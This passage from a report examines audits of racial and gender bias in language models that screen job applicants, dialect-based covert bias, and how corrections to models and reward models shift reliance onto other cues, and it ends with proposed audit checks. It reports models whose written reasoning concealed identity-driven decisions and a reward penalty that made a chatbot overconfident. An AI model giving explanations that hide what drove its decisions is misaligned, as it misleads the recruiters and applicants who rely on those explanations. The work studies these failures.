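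Of three OpenAI models released in succession, the one with the smallest racial gap had the highest change rate for race. The racial gap went from +2.12 points in GPT-3.5-turbo to −0.61 in GPT-4o-mini and −0.14 in GPT-5.4-mini, and the gender gap went from +1.92 to −1.85 to +0.11. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers overshot and then approached neutrality as their methods matured. But the change rate for race went from 5.8 to 3.8 to 7.4 per cent. GPT-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, is a more extreme case, with a gap of only −0.16 points and a change rate of 11.7 per cent.

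The name changed Gemma-4-31B's decision in only 547 pairs, but 354 of those changes favoured the Black applicant. A developer would therefore choose GPT-5.4-mini to minimise the average gap, but Gemma to minimise how often names change decisions. Some of the changes may be server noise, which can occur even at temperature zero. Gao and colleagues do not report repeating identical queries, which would measure that noise.

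### Whether alignment training caused the reversal

Developers first train a language model to predict text. They then tune this *base model* to follow instructions and give answers that people approve of, a stage often called alignment. Gao and colleagues think changes in alignment may explain why the bias reversed.

Their data can't confirm it, because the "before" side of the comparison is a single model that developers had already trained on human feedback. The later models also differ from it in size and original training data. The direction of GPT-3.5's initial bias depends on the test, as *JobFair* found it biased against men in all three industries examined. In the later audit, GPT-3.5-turbo approved 91 per cent of applicants, while GPT-oss-120b approved 13 per cent on the race pairs, so their gaps are hard to compare. Gao and colleagues also switched off GPT-5.4-mini's hidden reasoning,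 which employers may well leave on.

They also argue that the race and gender gaps are correlated across models, as one would expect if a common alignment mechanism shifted both. The correlation in their table is about 0.31 over thirteen models but about −0.07 without GPT-3.5-turbo, so the later models don't support a common mechanism.

A better test compares tuned models with their own base models. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, did this for ten matched pairs. They generated résumés for 177 occupations and inserted a block of text that stated the candidate's gender, race and disability status. Each model then made 70,800 choices between two candidates, who usually differed in their qualifications too. A regression separated the two influences:

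log(P(choose i) / P(choose j)) = β × (difference in group) + δ × (difference in qualifications)

The table gives the coefficients, with the tuned figures obtained by adding the estimated effect of tuning to the base figures.

| Difference between the candidates | Base models | Tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Woman instead of man | +0.026 | +0.126 |
| Black instead of White | +0.019 | +0.096 |
| Disabled instead of non-disabled | −0.035 | −0.087 |
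| One more year of education | +0.021 | +0.097 |
| One more year of work experience | +0.094 | +0.399 |

Tuning did not change the sign of any coefficient. The base models already slightly favoured women and Black candidates, and tuning made both coefficients about five times as large. After tuning, the coefficient for women was 0.126, which means that the model picks a woman over an otherwise equal man about 53 times in 100, up from just under 51. Tuning therefore amplified an existing preference, whereas Gao and colleagues' explanation requires a reversal. Human employers give equally qualified Black applicants about 32 per cent fewer positive responses, but the models already differed from them in direction before tuning.

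Much of the fivefold increase arose because tuning made the models choose more decisively on everything in the résumé, including group membership. The base models chose almost at random, and tuning multiplied the weight on every qualification by between 3.4 and 4.5. Measured in years of education, the advantage for women rose only from about 1.2 to 1.3 years and the advantage for Black candidates from 0.9 to 1.0, while the disability penalty fell from 1.6 years to 0.9. Other measures give somewhat larger increases for women and Black candidates, about 40 to 50 per cent if measured in grades.

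Tuning also teaches a model many things at once, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of training meant to prevent discrimination. Wang and colleagues examined the tuning data of Olmo-3, the only model family in their sample with fully open data. In its safety examples, content advocating equal standing was 34 per cent less common for disability than for gender, and 40 per cent less common than for race. That fits the pattern of which groups gained from tuning, but nobody retrained the model on different data to test whether this difference caused it.

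*Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) also compared how much expertise base and tuned models attributed to different groups. Tuning generally raised the scores and left the order of the groups largely unchanged. Neither comparison used names on résumés, so the result from the fourteen-model audit still has not been tested directly. A direct test would compare one model's weights from before and after tuning, using the same pairs of names.

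### When the direction depends on the question

The same model can favour women in one decision and men in another. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026) tested seven older models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, on 120 real résumés, varying the names or pronouns. It asked them in separate queries whether to hire the candidate and how much to pay. Overall, women were about 14 per cent more likely to be hired than men with the same résumé. But all the models except GPT-4 and Gemini offered women less on average. The pay gap was small, under three cents in the dollar when averaged across industries.

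The traditional bias appeared to reverse in hiring decisions but survive in pay, so an audit of only one would miss the difference. Gerszberg and colleagues speculate that the models overcompensate when a question makes discrimination an obvious risk. They didn't test this, but it would explain why yes-or-no hiring decisions shifted more than salaries.

Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) found the pay gap again in a larger study, *Before a Human Reads the Name*. They made twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés and asked five models, acting as either an ordinary recruiter or a senior expert, to estimate a salary. The male versions got the higher average estimate in all ten combinations of model and role, by 0.98 to 2.82 per cent.

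However, the male and female versions also differed in their descriptions, with words such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. To separate the two influences, Keita and colleagues took 300 of the résumés and paired each gender's name, title and pronouns with each set of descriptions. The masculine descriptions raised the salary in all eight combinations tested. The male name, title and pronouns raised it significantly in only four, by between $911 and $1,731.

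In the main experiment, GPT-4o-mini in the recruiter role estimated pay $899 higher for the male version. With the descriptions held fixed, the male name, title and pronouns lowered its estimate by $329, a difference that chance could explain. The pay gap therefore seems to come from the wording of the descriptions, and doesn't contradict the model's preference for women in the fourteen-model audit.

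The preference for women also appears outside English. Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, converted 60 résumés into the standard Japanese format and had five models score them from 1 to 10 under matched male and female Japanese names. Women scored 0.16 points higher on average, and the difference was significant in every model except Llama 3.3 70B. Telling the models to disregard name and gender made no meaningful difference overall. With that instruction, Llama's preference for women was slightly larger and became significant.

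Removing the names eliminated nearly the whole effect, as expected if the name was the main sign of gender. But GPT-4o then refused to evaluate 42 per cent of the redacted résumés. Hoffstedde and colleagues also cite earlier work in which minor changes to a prompt often shifted or reversed the pattern of bias. A gap measured with one prompt may therefore be a poor guide to how the model behaves in an employer's own system.

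### Realistic job details and an internal edit

The fourteen-model audit gave the models almost no information about the job or the employer. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, showed that adding such details can bring out a bias that a simpler test misses. They used 111 real information technology résumés and varied the names and pronouns. Every prompt contained one of four instructions against bias, two of which explicitly ruled out favouring either side.

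With a short prompt, four open models treated Black and White applicants almost alike. When the researchers added that the job was at Meta and included text about the company's culture from its careers page, all four models favoured Black applicants, even though the instructions were the same.

To correct this, they computed directions for race and gender from the models' activations on a separate set of invented decisions. As a model read each résumé, they set its activations' component along each direction to the midpoint between the two groups. The table gives the racial gap in percentage points, averaged over the four instructions. Positive figures again mean that the models favoured White applicants. In the last two columns, the résumés had no names but mentioned an alumni network of either a historically Black college or a mostly White one.

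| Model | Short prompt, names | Meta prompt, names | Same, after edit | Meta prompt, colleges | Same, after edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 27B | −0.5 | −2.1 | +0.5 | −2.3 | −0.3 |
| Gemma-3 12B | +0.7 | −10.3 | −0.2 | −7.6 | +2.1 |
| Gemma-3 27B | −0.5 | −3.8 | −0.5 | −2.6 | −1.0 |
| Mistral Small 24B | −1.9 | −11.6 | +0.6 | −7.6 | +1.0 |

The edit is one of the more successful corrections in hiring. It brought every name-based gap to within about half a point of zero, even on résumés unlike the text used to find the directions. It also reduced the effect of applicants' colleges, which the researchers had not used to find the race direction. Deleting only the names would have left that effect in place.

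The fix did not quite remove the bias. When colleges signalled race, Gemma-3 12B went from favouring Black applicants by 7.6 points to favouring White applicants by 2.1, and it favoured White applicants under all four instructions. This is a small reversal, though part of it may be chance because there were only about 220 pairs per instruction. When names signalled race, the model's average gap was −0.2 points, but the gap ranged from −1.8 to +2.7 depending on the instruction. Karvonen and Marks report only net gaps, so names may still have changed decisions in both directions.

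The edit also raised Gemma-3 12B's overall acceptance rate, from 53.5 to 67 per cent in the Meta setting with names. Removing the racial gap can't explain the whole increase, because the rate for Black applicants also rose, from about 59 to 67 per cent. The model's score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell by 3.7 points, while the other three models lost about a point or less.

With the Meta text, the commercial models GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured Black applicants by 6 to 9 points, much like the open models before the edit. Deleting the diversity-related passages from the text left similar gaps, so those passages were not the cause. Asking the models to write out brief reasoning first mostly removed the racial gap, but it returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates. Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaced Claude 4 Sonnet in that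 last test because Claude 4 Sonnet rejected nearly everyone.

None of the written reasoning mentioned race or gender. In one setting, the researchers looked at 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the applicant's identity changed. For the same military career, it called a Black woman's IT skills transferable but held a White man's lack of experience at modern technology companies against him. A recruiter who read either explanation alone would have had no reason to suspect bias.

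### Favourable to the name, unfavourable to the dialect

Corrections that make a model treat a group's names favourably may not change how it treats other signs that someone belongs to the group. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) tested this in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* without mentioning race to the models. They showed language models texts in African American English and in standardised American English, and asked about each text's writer. Many pairs of texts had the same meaning, such as "I be so happy" and "I am so happy".

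Researchers compared the adjectives that the models linked most strongly to each dialect with adjectives from surveys of American racial stereotypes going back to 1933. The models' associations with African American English were more negative than any the surveys had recorded. When the researchers asked the same models about African Americans directly, the answers were much more positive. In GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which developers had trained on human feedback, the strongest associations were all positive when African Americans were named but all negative for the dialect.

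The difference also affected the models' decisions. They matched speakers of African American English to less prestigious jobs, and in a hypothetical murder case they chose the death penalty more often when the defendant's statement was in that dialect. Texts in Appalachian English or with random errors did not produce the same pattern, so a general bias against non-standard writing can't fully explain it. Hofmann and colleagues conclude that training on human feedback widened the gap between what models write about African Americans and how they judge African American English. In this report's terms, the dependency on race became undetectable to any audit that names the group.

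*Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) found the same split in 19 newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Törnberg asked the models yes-or-no questions about people in short texts, varying either the name or the dialect. The table gives the average difference in the share of yes answers, in percentage points.

| Question | Black name instead of White name | African American English instead of standard English |
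|---|---|---|
| Hireable? | +3.1 | −30.5 |
| Self-disciplined? | −6.0 | −14.8 |

On average, all 19 models rated people with Black names as more hireable and people who used the dialect as less hireable. Yet 18 of them rated people with Black names as less self-disciplined. Törnberg suggests that developers overcorrected the kind of bias that auditors check most often, bias about names in hiring, and left the rest alone. The pattern fits that explanation, but he tested no base models, so he can't show that tuning produced it.

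The sizes of the effects in the two columns are not directly comparable, because changing the dialect alters many words rather than just a name, and the dialect results for these two questions come from 15 pairs of texts. Whether the model should always ignore dialect is also debatable. For a job that involves writing formal English, a text in another dialect might be weak evidence of a missing skill. That argument is much harder to make for questions about intelligence or self-discipline, where the models also gave the dialect lower scores.

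Later work has extended the finding to other settings. Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, found covert bias against Nigerian varieties of English, as well as African American English, in judgements about housing. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) reports stronger bias when a model compares texts directly, as it might when ranking applicants. The reward models that developers use for tuning may be a cause. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites evidence that these models are on average 4 per cent less accurate on texts in African American English and often score such texts lower. If so, tuning could train a chatbot to describe a group favourably while still penalising how some of its members write.

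### How the law treats a reversed preference

American employment law does not excuse a preference just because it favours a historically disadvantaged group. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 protects every individual from discrimination by race or sex. In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), the Supreme Court held unanimously that plaintiffs from a majority group do not have to meet a higher standard of proof than other plaintiffs.

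The *four-fifths rule*, a common screening test for unequal outcomes, also applies the same way whichever group is favoured. An auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate, and a result below 0.8 suggests a possible problem. In the fourteen-model audit, the rule would flag none of the racial gaps. Even for Llama-3.1-8B, the rate for White names was about 93 per cent of the rate for Black names. The only gender gap it would flag is Claude 3 Haiku's, where men got a yes about 79 per cent as often as women.

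In *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions*, Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues (2025) applied the rule to about 10,000 real applications with the names removed. Across nine general-purpose models, the lowest ratio for any racial group ranged from 0.64 to 0.81. GPT-4o gave a high score to 68.5 per cent of White applicants, 65.9 per cent of Black applicants and 76.6 per cent of Asian applicants, the highest share of any group. These gaps could reflect differences in qualifications, bias from cues other than names, or both. The researchers work for Eightfold, whose own screening model did better in the comparison.

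## Corrections that move reliance to another cue

Deleting names from job applications can make a model rely more on other signs of an applicant's group. Researchers working on reward models call this kind of shift *substitution*.

### Why a second cue takes over

Suppose past ratings gave applicants 10 points per unit of merit, plus 4 points if they belonged to group A. As in the earlier relocation example, four in five A applicants and one in five B applicants list a certain sports club. The groups are the same size, and merit is unrelated to group or club. A model trained to predict these ratings from merit, name and club learns the actual rule, which adds 4 points for a group A name and none for the club.

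The developer then deletes the names and trains the model again. Among club members, 80 per cent belong to group A, so their ratings contain an average bonus of 3.2 points. For everyone else, the average is 0.8. The model now makes its best predictions by giving club members the difference:

club effect = 4 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 2.4

| Correction | Effect of name | Effect of club | Average gap between equally qualified A and B applicants |
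|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Delete names and retrain | 0 | 2.4 | 1.44 |
| Subtract 4 points from A applicants, no retraining | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Retraining without names removed almost two thirds of the gap, but the club, which had no effect before, now moves scores by 2.4 points. Adding a name-swapped copy of every résumé would have the same result, because the copies keep the biased ratings. How much reliance moves depends on how strongly the two cues are correlated. If the club were equally common in both groups, no reliance would move to it. If all A applicants and no B applicants were members, the full 4 points would move.

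### Image classifiers with two misleading cues

The best-known demonstration comes from image recognition. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) pasted cars onto backgrounds and trained networks to tell urban cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. The background and an object beside the car, such as a stop sign or a cow, each matched the type of car in 95 per cent of the training images.

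The table shows how many points accuracy fell below its usual level when one or both cues pointed to the wrong answer. Group DRO and another method called DI need labels for the cues they correct.

| Training | Cue labels used | Only background misleads | Only object misleads | Both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | none | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Group DRO | background | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
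| Group DRO | object | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| Group DRO | both | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |
| DI | background | −2.2 | 27.0 | 25.2 |
| Last Layer Ensemble | none | 2.1 | 2.7 | 5.9 |

Correcting for the background more than doubled the accuracy lost to a misleading object, and correcting for the object doubled the accuracy lost to a misleading background. Group DRO, which used labels for both cues, reduced both losses but lowered usual accuracy from 97.6 to 91.6 per cent.

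These figures probably overstate how much reliance moved. In images where only the object is misleading, the background still indicates the right answer, and an ordinary network can use it to offset the object's influence. A correction that removes the background's influence also removes this offset, so errors rise even if the network relies on the object exactly as before.

Averaging Li and colleagues' results over helpful and misleading backgrounds gives a fairer comparison. On that average, a misleading object lowered the ordinary network's accuracy by about 33 points. After correction for the background, the drop was 40 points with Group DRO and 28 with DI. Group DRO does seem to have moved some reliance to the object, but DI did not.

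Methods that guess the cue labels can correct for whichever cue the network learned first. JTT trains a first model briefly, then repeats the examples that model gets wrong. When the first model trained for one pass through the data, JTT improved on the background cue and got worse on the object cue. With two passes, the opposite happened. After one pass the network's answers mostly followed the background, agreeing with it 82.6 per cent of the time, but after two passes they followed both cues about equally.

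Li and colleagues avoided the trade-off with their Last Layer Ensemble method. It trains separate last layers on images with different cues altered, plus a classifier that sets each layer's weight for a given image. This reduced every loss in the table while keeping the usual accuracy at 96.7 per cent. The method needs no cue labels, but developers must know in advance which kinds of cue to alter.

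Networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, treat a watermark in Chinese characters as a sign of a cardboard box. Adding such a watermark to every test image lowered one network's accuracy from 76.1 to 49.4 per cent. Training on images with altered textures made the network rely less on texture, but the watermark then raised its accuracy on cardboard boxes by 36 points instead of 30. The six-point difference amounts to only three images, because each class has 50 test images. *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (2024), a survey of language models that learn from examples in the prompt, lists the interaction between several such cues as an open problem, especially when the cues are unknown.

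### Correcting one social bias at a time

Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025), in *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, looked for similar side effects between social biases. They applied four corrections to ten language models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, targeting gender, race, religion or profession one at a time. Two corrections removed a bias direction from the activations, one at a single layer and the other at the last five layers. The third was the weight-editing method of Xu, Xu and colleagues, and the fourth was an instruction in the prompt to avoid the bias. After each of the 160 experiments, they tested the model on all four categories of StereoSet.

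Their main measure combines the stereotype score S, for which 50 is ideal, with *coherence*, the percentage of items for which the model prefers a sensible continuation to an unrelated one:

overall score = coherence × min(S, 100 − S) / 50

The targeted category's overall score improved significantly in only 20.6 per cent of experiments. Scores in the other categories worsened significantly in 31.5 per cent of tests. Corrections aimed at race lowered the race score by 1.70 points on average and the profession score by 3.20.

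A lower overall score does not necessarily mean more bias, because lower coherence also reduces it. A model with a coherence of 90 and an S of 60 has an overall score of 72. If a correction lowers its coherence to 80 and leaves S unchanged, the score falls to 64, although the model selects stereotypes as often as before. Seven of the ten models became less coherent on average. Chand and colleagues also plotted the stereotype scores separately, and many corrections that lowered the targeted score raised others, which is better evidence that bias moved.

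The weight-editing method lowered the targeted stereotype score in 72.5 per cent of runs, compared with 35 per cent for the single-layer edit. Any decrease counted as a success, including one from 50 to 40.

The largest side effects, both good and bad, were in religion. Chand and colleagues suggest that models represent religion, gender and ethnicity in overlapping ways, so an edit to one disturbs the others. The results are consistent with this explanation, but the religion test had only 78 items, so one changed answer moves the score by 1.3 points. They also compared the edited models only with unedited ones. Without an equally strong edit in a random direction, it is hard to know how much of the damage came from the overlap and how much would follow from any edit of that strength.

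### From a corrected reward to a trained policy

In the toy example, subtracting the name bonus without retraining did not move reliance to another cue. Many corrections to reward models also only subtract an estimated effect from the score. But developers then train a policy on the corrected scores, and Lamparth and colleagues show that reliance can move to another cue during that training.

They describe a reward model's reliance on its cues as a set of regression coefficients. The developer lists some features of answers, such as length and confidence, and measures them on a collection of prompts and answers, the *audit data*. With φ for the list of features, r for the reward model's score and E for an average over the audit data, the coefficients are

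g = (E[φφᵀ])⁻¹ E[φr]

Each coefficient is the change in score that goes with one feature when the others on the list stay the same. To correct for the first feature, say length, the developer subtracts its contribution:

r′ = r − g₁φ₁

A new regression on the same data will give a coefficient of exactly zero for length and leave the others unchanged. This follows from the algebra, so it is not evidence that the correction will work elsewhere.

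The length coefficient can differ between the audit answers and the trained policy's answers. Suppose a reward model adds 1 point per 100 tokens up to 300 tokens and none beyond that. If all the audit answers are shorter than 300 tokens, the developer will subtract 1 point per 100 tokens from every answer. The corrected score doesn't depend on length below 300 tokens, but it falls with length above that. If the policy writes answers of 400 to 600 tokens, the length bias in their scores will be reversed, and the audit data could not have shown this. Lamparth and colleagues' retest of a published length calibration also found reversals within prompts.

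Even if the coefficients are the same everywhere, the policy's other habits can change. In their analysis, training stops at the best balance between a high score and staying close to the starting model:

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β)

Here π₀(y) is the probability that the starting model gives answer y, π(y) is the probability after training, and β is the cost of moving away from the starting model. Suppose the score is a × length + b × confidence, with each feature measured in standard deviations from its average. If the two features follow a normal distribution with correlation ρ in the starting model's answers, training shifts their averages by

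length: (a + ρb)/β

confidence: (b + ρa)/β

Let a be 1, b be 0.2 and β be 1, and let longer answers tend to be less confident, with ρ at −0.5.

| Reward used in training | Shift in length | Shift in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Original | +0.9 | −0.3 |
| Length term removed | −0.1 | +0.2 |

The reward for confidence is 0.2 in both rows, but the corrected reward produces a policy whose confidence is half a standard deviation higher. Rewarding length had favoured long, hedged answers, which kept confidence down. In the club example the corrected model acquired a new dependency, whereas here the reward model relies on confidence as much as before and only the policy's behaviour changes.

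### Five outcomes

Lamparth and colleagues classify corrections by comparing a policy trained on the corrected reward with one trained on the original. They check whether the answers' true quality changed and whether any unwanted feature other than the targeted one changed on average.

| True quality | No other unwanted feature changes | Another unwanted feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Contaminated success |
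| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

"Overcorrection" in this table means lower quality, not a reversed sign, and the table does not record the direction of the remaining length effect. A correction that moves the length coefficient from +4 to −3 on the audit data counts as a mitigation under their definition, because the coefficient is smaller in magnitude. If quality also rises and nothing else changes, the correction counts as a success even though the dependency has reversed.

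A change in another unwanted feature counts whether the feature increases or decreases. If ρ were +0.5 in the example above, removing the length reward would lower confidence by half a standard deviation. The correction would still fall in the right-hand column, even though the drop might be welcome in an overconfident chatbot.

Changing only the audit data can also change the outcome. In one simulation, the reward had a curved relationship with the targeted feature, so the feature's estimated coefficient depended on where the audit answers lay. Audit data centred at −1.5 gave a coefficient of −1.4, and subtracting it led to a contaminated success. Audit data centred at zero gave a coefficient of +1.0, and subtracting it led to harmful substitution. The reward model and starting policy were the same in both cases.

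### What audit data can and cannot establish

The first of two theorems about audit data shows that a developer can't use this data alone to distinguish success, contaminated success, substitution and overcorrection, even if they know the true quality of every audit answer.

The proof constructs four cases with identical audit data and different outcomes. Answers have three features, which we can think of as length, confidence and quality. The reward model adds all three, although only quality matters, and the correction removes length from the sum. In the audit data, the three features are uncorrelated. The cases differ only in how length correlates with the other two in the starting model's answers. If β is 1, then under the formula for the policy's shift, removing length changes average confidence and average quality by minus their respective correlations with length.

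| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The audit data, the reward model and the correction are the same in all four cases, so any score calculated from them must also be the same. The normal distributions and the simple sum make the calculation easy. The formal proof also limits answers to a large finite range to keep rewards bounded.

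This is an existence proof, so it doesn't show how often audits mislead in practice. It also depends on the audit answers being distributed differently from the starting model's own. If the audit answers come from the starting model and the developer knows β, the developer can reweight them by exp(r/β) to estimate what each trained policy would write. This works poorly when the trained policy often produces answers that are rare under the starting model.

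Audits that check only rankings also miss changes in the scale of the scores. Doubling every score leaves all rankings unchanged but has the same effect on training as halving β, which makes the policy move further from its starting point.

According to the second theorem, developers can identify the outcome if they also measure the answers of both trained policies. The proof is short because the outcomes are defined by changes in average quality and in the averages of the other unwanted features, which these measurements provide. The result depends heavily on its assumptions. Rewards must be bounded, no feature may duplicate another, and each must be able to vary while the rest stay fixed. The developer must also know the true quality of the answers and have a complete list of the unwanted features, which is rarely possible in practice. Developers would still need to turn the theorem into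 a workable set of checks.

### A length penalty that made a chatbot overconfident

Lamparth and colleagues also trained a policy to see whether substitution occurs in practice. They used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small chatbot, and the reward model Skywork-Llama-8B. For each prompt, the training algorithm, GRPO, samples several answers and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. The reward was

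r − λ × tokens/100

with λ set to 0, 4 or 8, and four training runs for each value. Going from no penalty to the strongest one changed the averages as follows.

| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Length, tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Stated confidence, from 0 to 1 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a correct answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, open-ended factual questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

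Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, did not change. Training without the penalty left confidence and TriviaQA accuracy at the original model's level, so the penalty, rather than training in general, caused the changes.

The researchers class this as harmful substitution. The rise in confidence makes sense, because hedging takes extra words and, as Fein and colleagues found, reward models already score it lower. But the experiment doesn't show that higher confidence caused the loss of accuracy. Confidence rose by only 0.04, while accuracy fell by 15 percentage points. A strong penalty could also lower accuracy directly, by making the model less likely to work towards an answer. Most of the damage would then be what the researchers call overcorrection.

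The penalty was also very strong. At about four characters per token, a λ of 8 is roughly 20 times the penalty per character that Huang and colleagues used, though reward scales differ. It is unclear how much length bias there was to correct, because the same reward model had favoured longer answers to general instructions but penalised padded solutions to mathematics problems. We can't infer from a single 3-billion-parameter model trained with one reward model how a mild, well-fitted correction would affect a much larger chatbot.

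Sycophancy did not change significantly in the experiment, although another result suggested that it might. The researchers examined 14,375 answers from eight language models to people whom other Reddit users had judged to be at fault in the conflicts they described. After accounting for the model and the prompt, answers that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than those that didn't, so a length penalty could favour taking the user's side. The models' yes-or-no verdicts, which were requested separately, had no reliable link to length.

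### The evidence in 30 published works

Lamparth and colleagues then examined 30 published works on correcting biases in rewards and preference training. They counted a work as a demonstrated success only if it showed that the resulting policy's answers improved in quality and that a stated list of other unwanted features did not change. They took margins of error into account where a work reported them, and otherwise went by the direction of the change.

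None of the 30 works met the standard. In five, true quality fell in at least one setting. For two of those five, the fall appeared when Lamparth and colleagues retested regression calibration and the probe method. Another twelve reported better answers from the policy but did not track a full list of other features. The remaining thirteen did not measure the quality of the policy's answers.

These counts describe missing evidence, so many of the corrections may still have worked. The twelve works with better answers could be clean successes or contaminated ones, and Lamparth and colleagues think some could be harmful substitution, presumably because the quality measures can mislead. But none of the 30 measured the confidence stated in the policy's answers, one of the features a length correction seems most likely to change.

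Meeting the standard would rule out substitution only for the listed features. The standard would also miss changes that leave an average unchanged. If a correction made a chatbot more confident about medicine and less confident about history, its average confidence could stay at 0.80.

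## What to require before calling a dependency removed

A developer who says a correction removed a name bias could mean any of three things, each harder to establish than the last.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | When it is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions are neutral on the audited cue | New counterfactual pairs on which the signed effect and the change rate both stay within limits set in advance | The auditor can test the cue in every form it will take |
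| The model does not use the cue in a stated domain | The same results across that domain's prompts and settings, including for indirect versions of the cue, with no shift to other cues | The model will make decisions about people |
| The model does not encode the cue | Newly trained probes that do no better than chance | Other people will train new systems on the model's representations |

When the cue is the position of an option in a benchmark, showing that the model is neutral on that cue may be enough, because the auditor can test every order the benchmark will use. Testing only names is not enough, because applicants also reveal their background through colleges, clubs and dialect, and models that rated Black names favourably still marked down African American English. An employer therefore needs evidence that the model doesn't use the cue in the employer's own domain, and the developer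 has to state which jobs, languages, prompts and settings that domain covers.

Few users need a model that doesn't encode the cue at all. A chatbot, for example, has to represent gender to interpret a pronoun. In Han, Baldwin and Cohn's work, adversarial training made decisions much more equal even though probes could still detect race.

A probe can also fail to find a cue that the model uses. In Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell's toy example, no probe could have identified the group from the corrected predictions, although those predictions still depended on the group. To catch this, the auditor should train the probe on counterfactual pairs, where other differences between the groups can't mask the cue.

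### Ten checks and what each one catches

| Check | Failure it catches |
|---|---|
| 1. A margin fixed before the audit | Too little data, or a tolerance chosen to fit the result |
| 2. Audit pairs that the developer did not use to tune the correction | A correction that works only for the names it was fitted to |
| 3. Signed effect and change rate, overall and by subgroup | A remaining or reversed dependency, and opposite effects that cancel |
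| 4. Several correction strengths | Overshoot |
| 5. Test data where the cue agrees with the label, and test data where it disagrees | A reversal that a one-sided test rewards |
| 6. Indirect versions of the cue | A hidden dependency |
| 7. Other cues | Relocation |
| 8. Task accuracy | A model that is neutral because it no longer works |
| 9. A newly trained probe, or brief retraining | A cue or dependency that the correction suppressed but did not remove |
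| 10. For reward models, the outputs of a model optimised on the corrected scores | Substitution during optimisation |

The first four checks and the accuracy check are enough to claim that a model is neutral on the audited cue. Claiming that the model doesn't use the cue requires the first eight, plus the tenth if the model supplies rewards. Probes test whether the model encodes the cue, and retraining matters for any model that will be trained further.

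### Testing against a margin

Suppose a developer audits a corrected model on 500 pairs, and the name changes the decision in ten of them, seven in favour of group A and three in favour of group B. McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.34, so the developer reports no significant effect. But the signed effect is 0.8 percentage points in favour of group A, and the data are compatible with effects from about −0.2 to +1.8, so the audit was too small to show whether the model still favours one group overall.

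An equivalence test puts the burden of proof on the developer. The auditor first declares a margin m, the largest effect that would still count as negligible, then runs two one-sided tests. One checks whether the data rule out an effect of +m or more, and the other checks for −m or less. If both succeed at the 5 per cent level, the auditor concludes that the effect lies within the margin. This is equivalent to requiring the whole 90 per cent confidence interval to lie between −m and +m. The interval is 90 rather than 95 per cent because each test leaves out 5 per cent at one end.

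For n independent pairs with a change rate d and a small signed effect, the interval extends on each side of the estimate by about

1.645 × √(d/n)

With a change rate of 2 per cent, an audit of 24,024 pairs gives an interval of ±0.15 points and an audit of 500 pairs gives ±1.04. If the margin is 0.5 points, the larger audit passes if its estimate is within about 0.35 points of zero, but the smaller one can't pass even if its estimate is zero.

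Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, gives a formula for planning such a test. The setting is different, since Singh compares compressed models with their originals, but the statistics are the same:

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × d / m²

For a change rate of 2 per cent and a margin of 0.5 points, n is about 4,950. When the true effect is zero, this gives an 80 per cent chance of clearing each limit separately, but only about a 60 per cent chance of clearing both. Singh describes the 80 per cent as the chance of passing, which requires clearing both. Replacing 0.842 with 1.282 raises that chance to 80 per cent and n to about 6,850. Halving the margin quadruples the number of pairs.

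The required number also grows with the change rate, so a correction that balances the changes without reducing them makes equivalence harder to prove, but still possible. For GPT-5.4-mini, the 95 per cent interval that Gao and colleagues published for the racial gap implies a 90 per cent interval of about −0.43 to +0.15 points, which would pass a margin of 0.5. Yet the name still changed 7.4 per cent of the model's decisions. An auditor should therefore also set a limit for the change rate, measured against the noise floor, and require the upper end of the rate's confidence interval to stay below it.

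Average accuracy can miss changes in which questions a model gets right. In Singh's survey of published results, a compressed model had exactly the same accuracy as its original in 145 of 1,707 comparisons, but in 128 of those it got different questions right. Singh also examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was equivalent to its original and found none with a numerical margin declared in advance.

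### Choosing the margin

A margin needs a reason that people affected by the decision could dispute. In hiring, a margin of 0.5 percentage points allows one group five extra interviews per 1,000 applicants, a little under a third of the gap that Kline, Rose and Walters measured among human recruiters.

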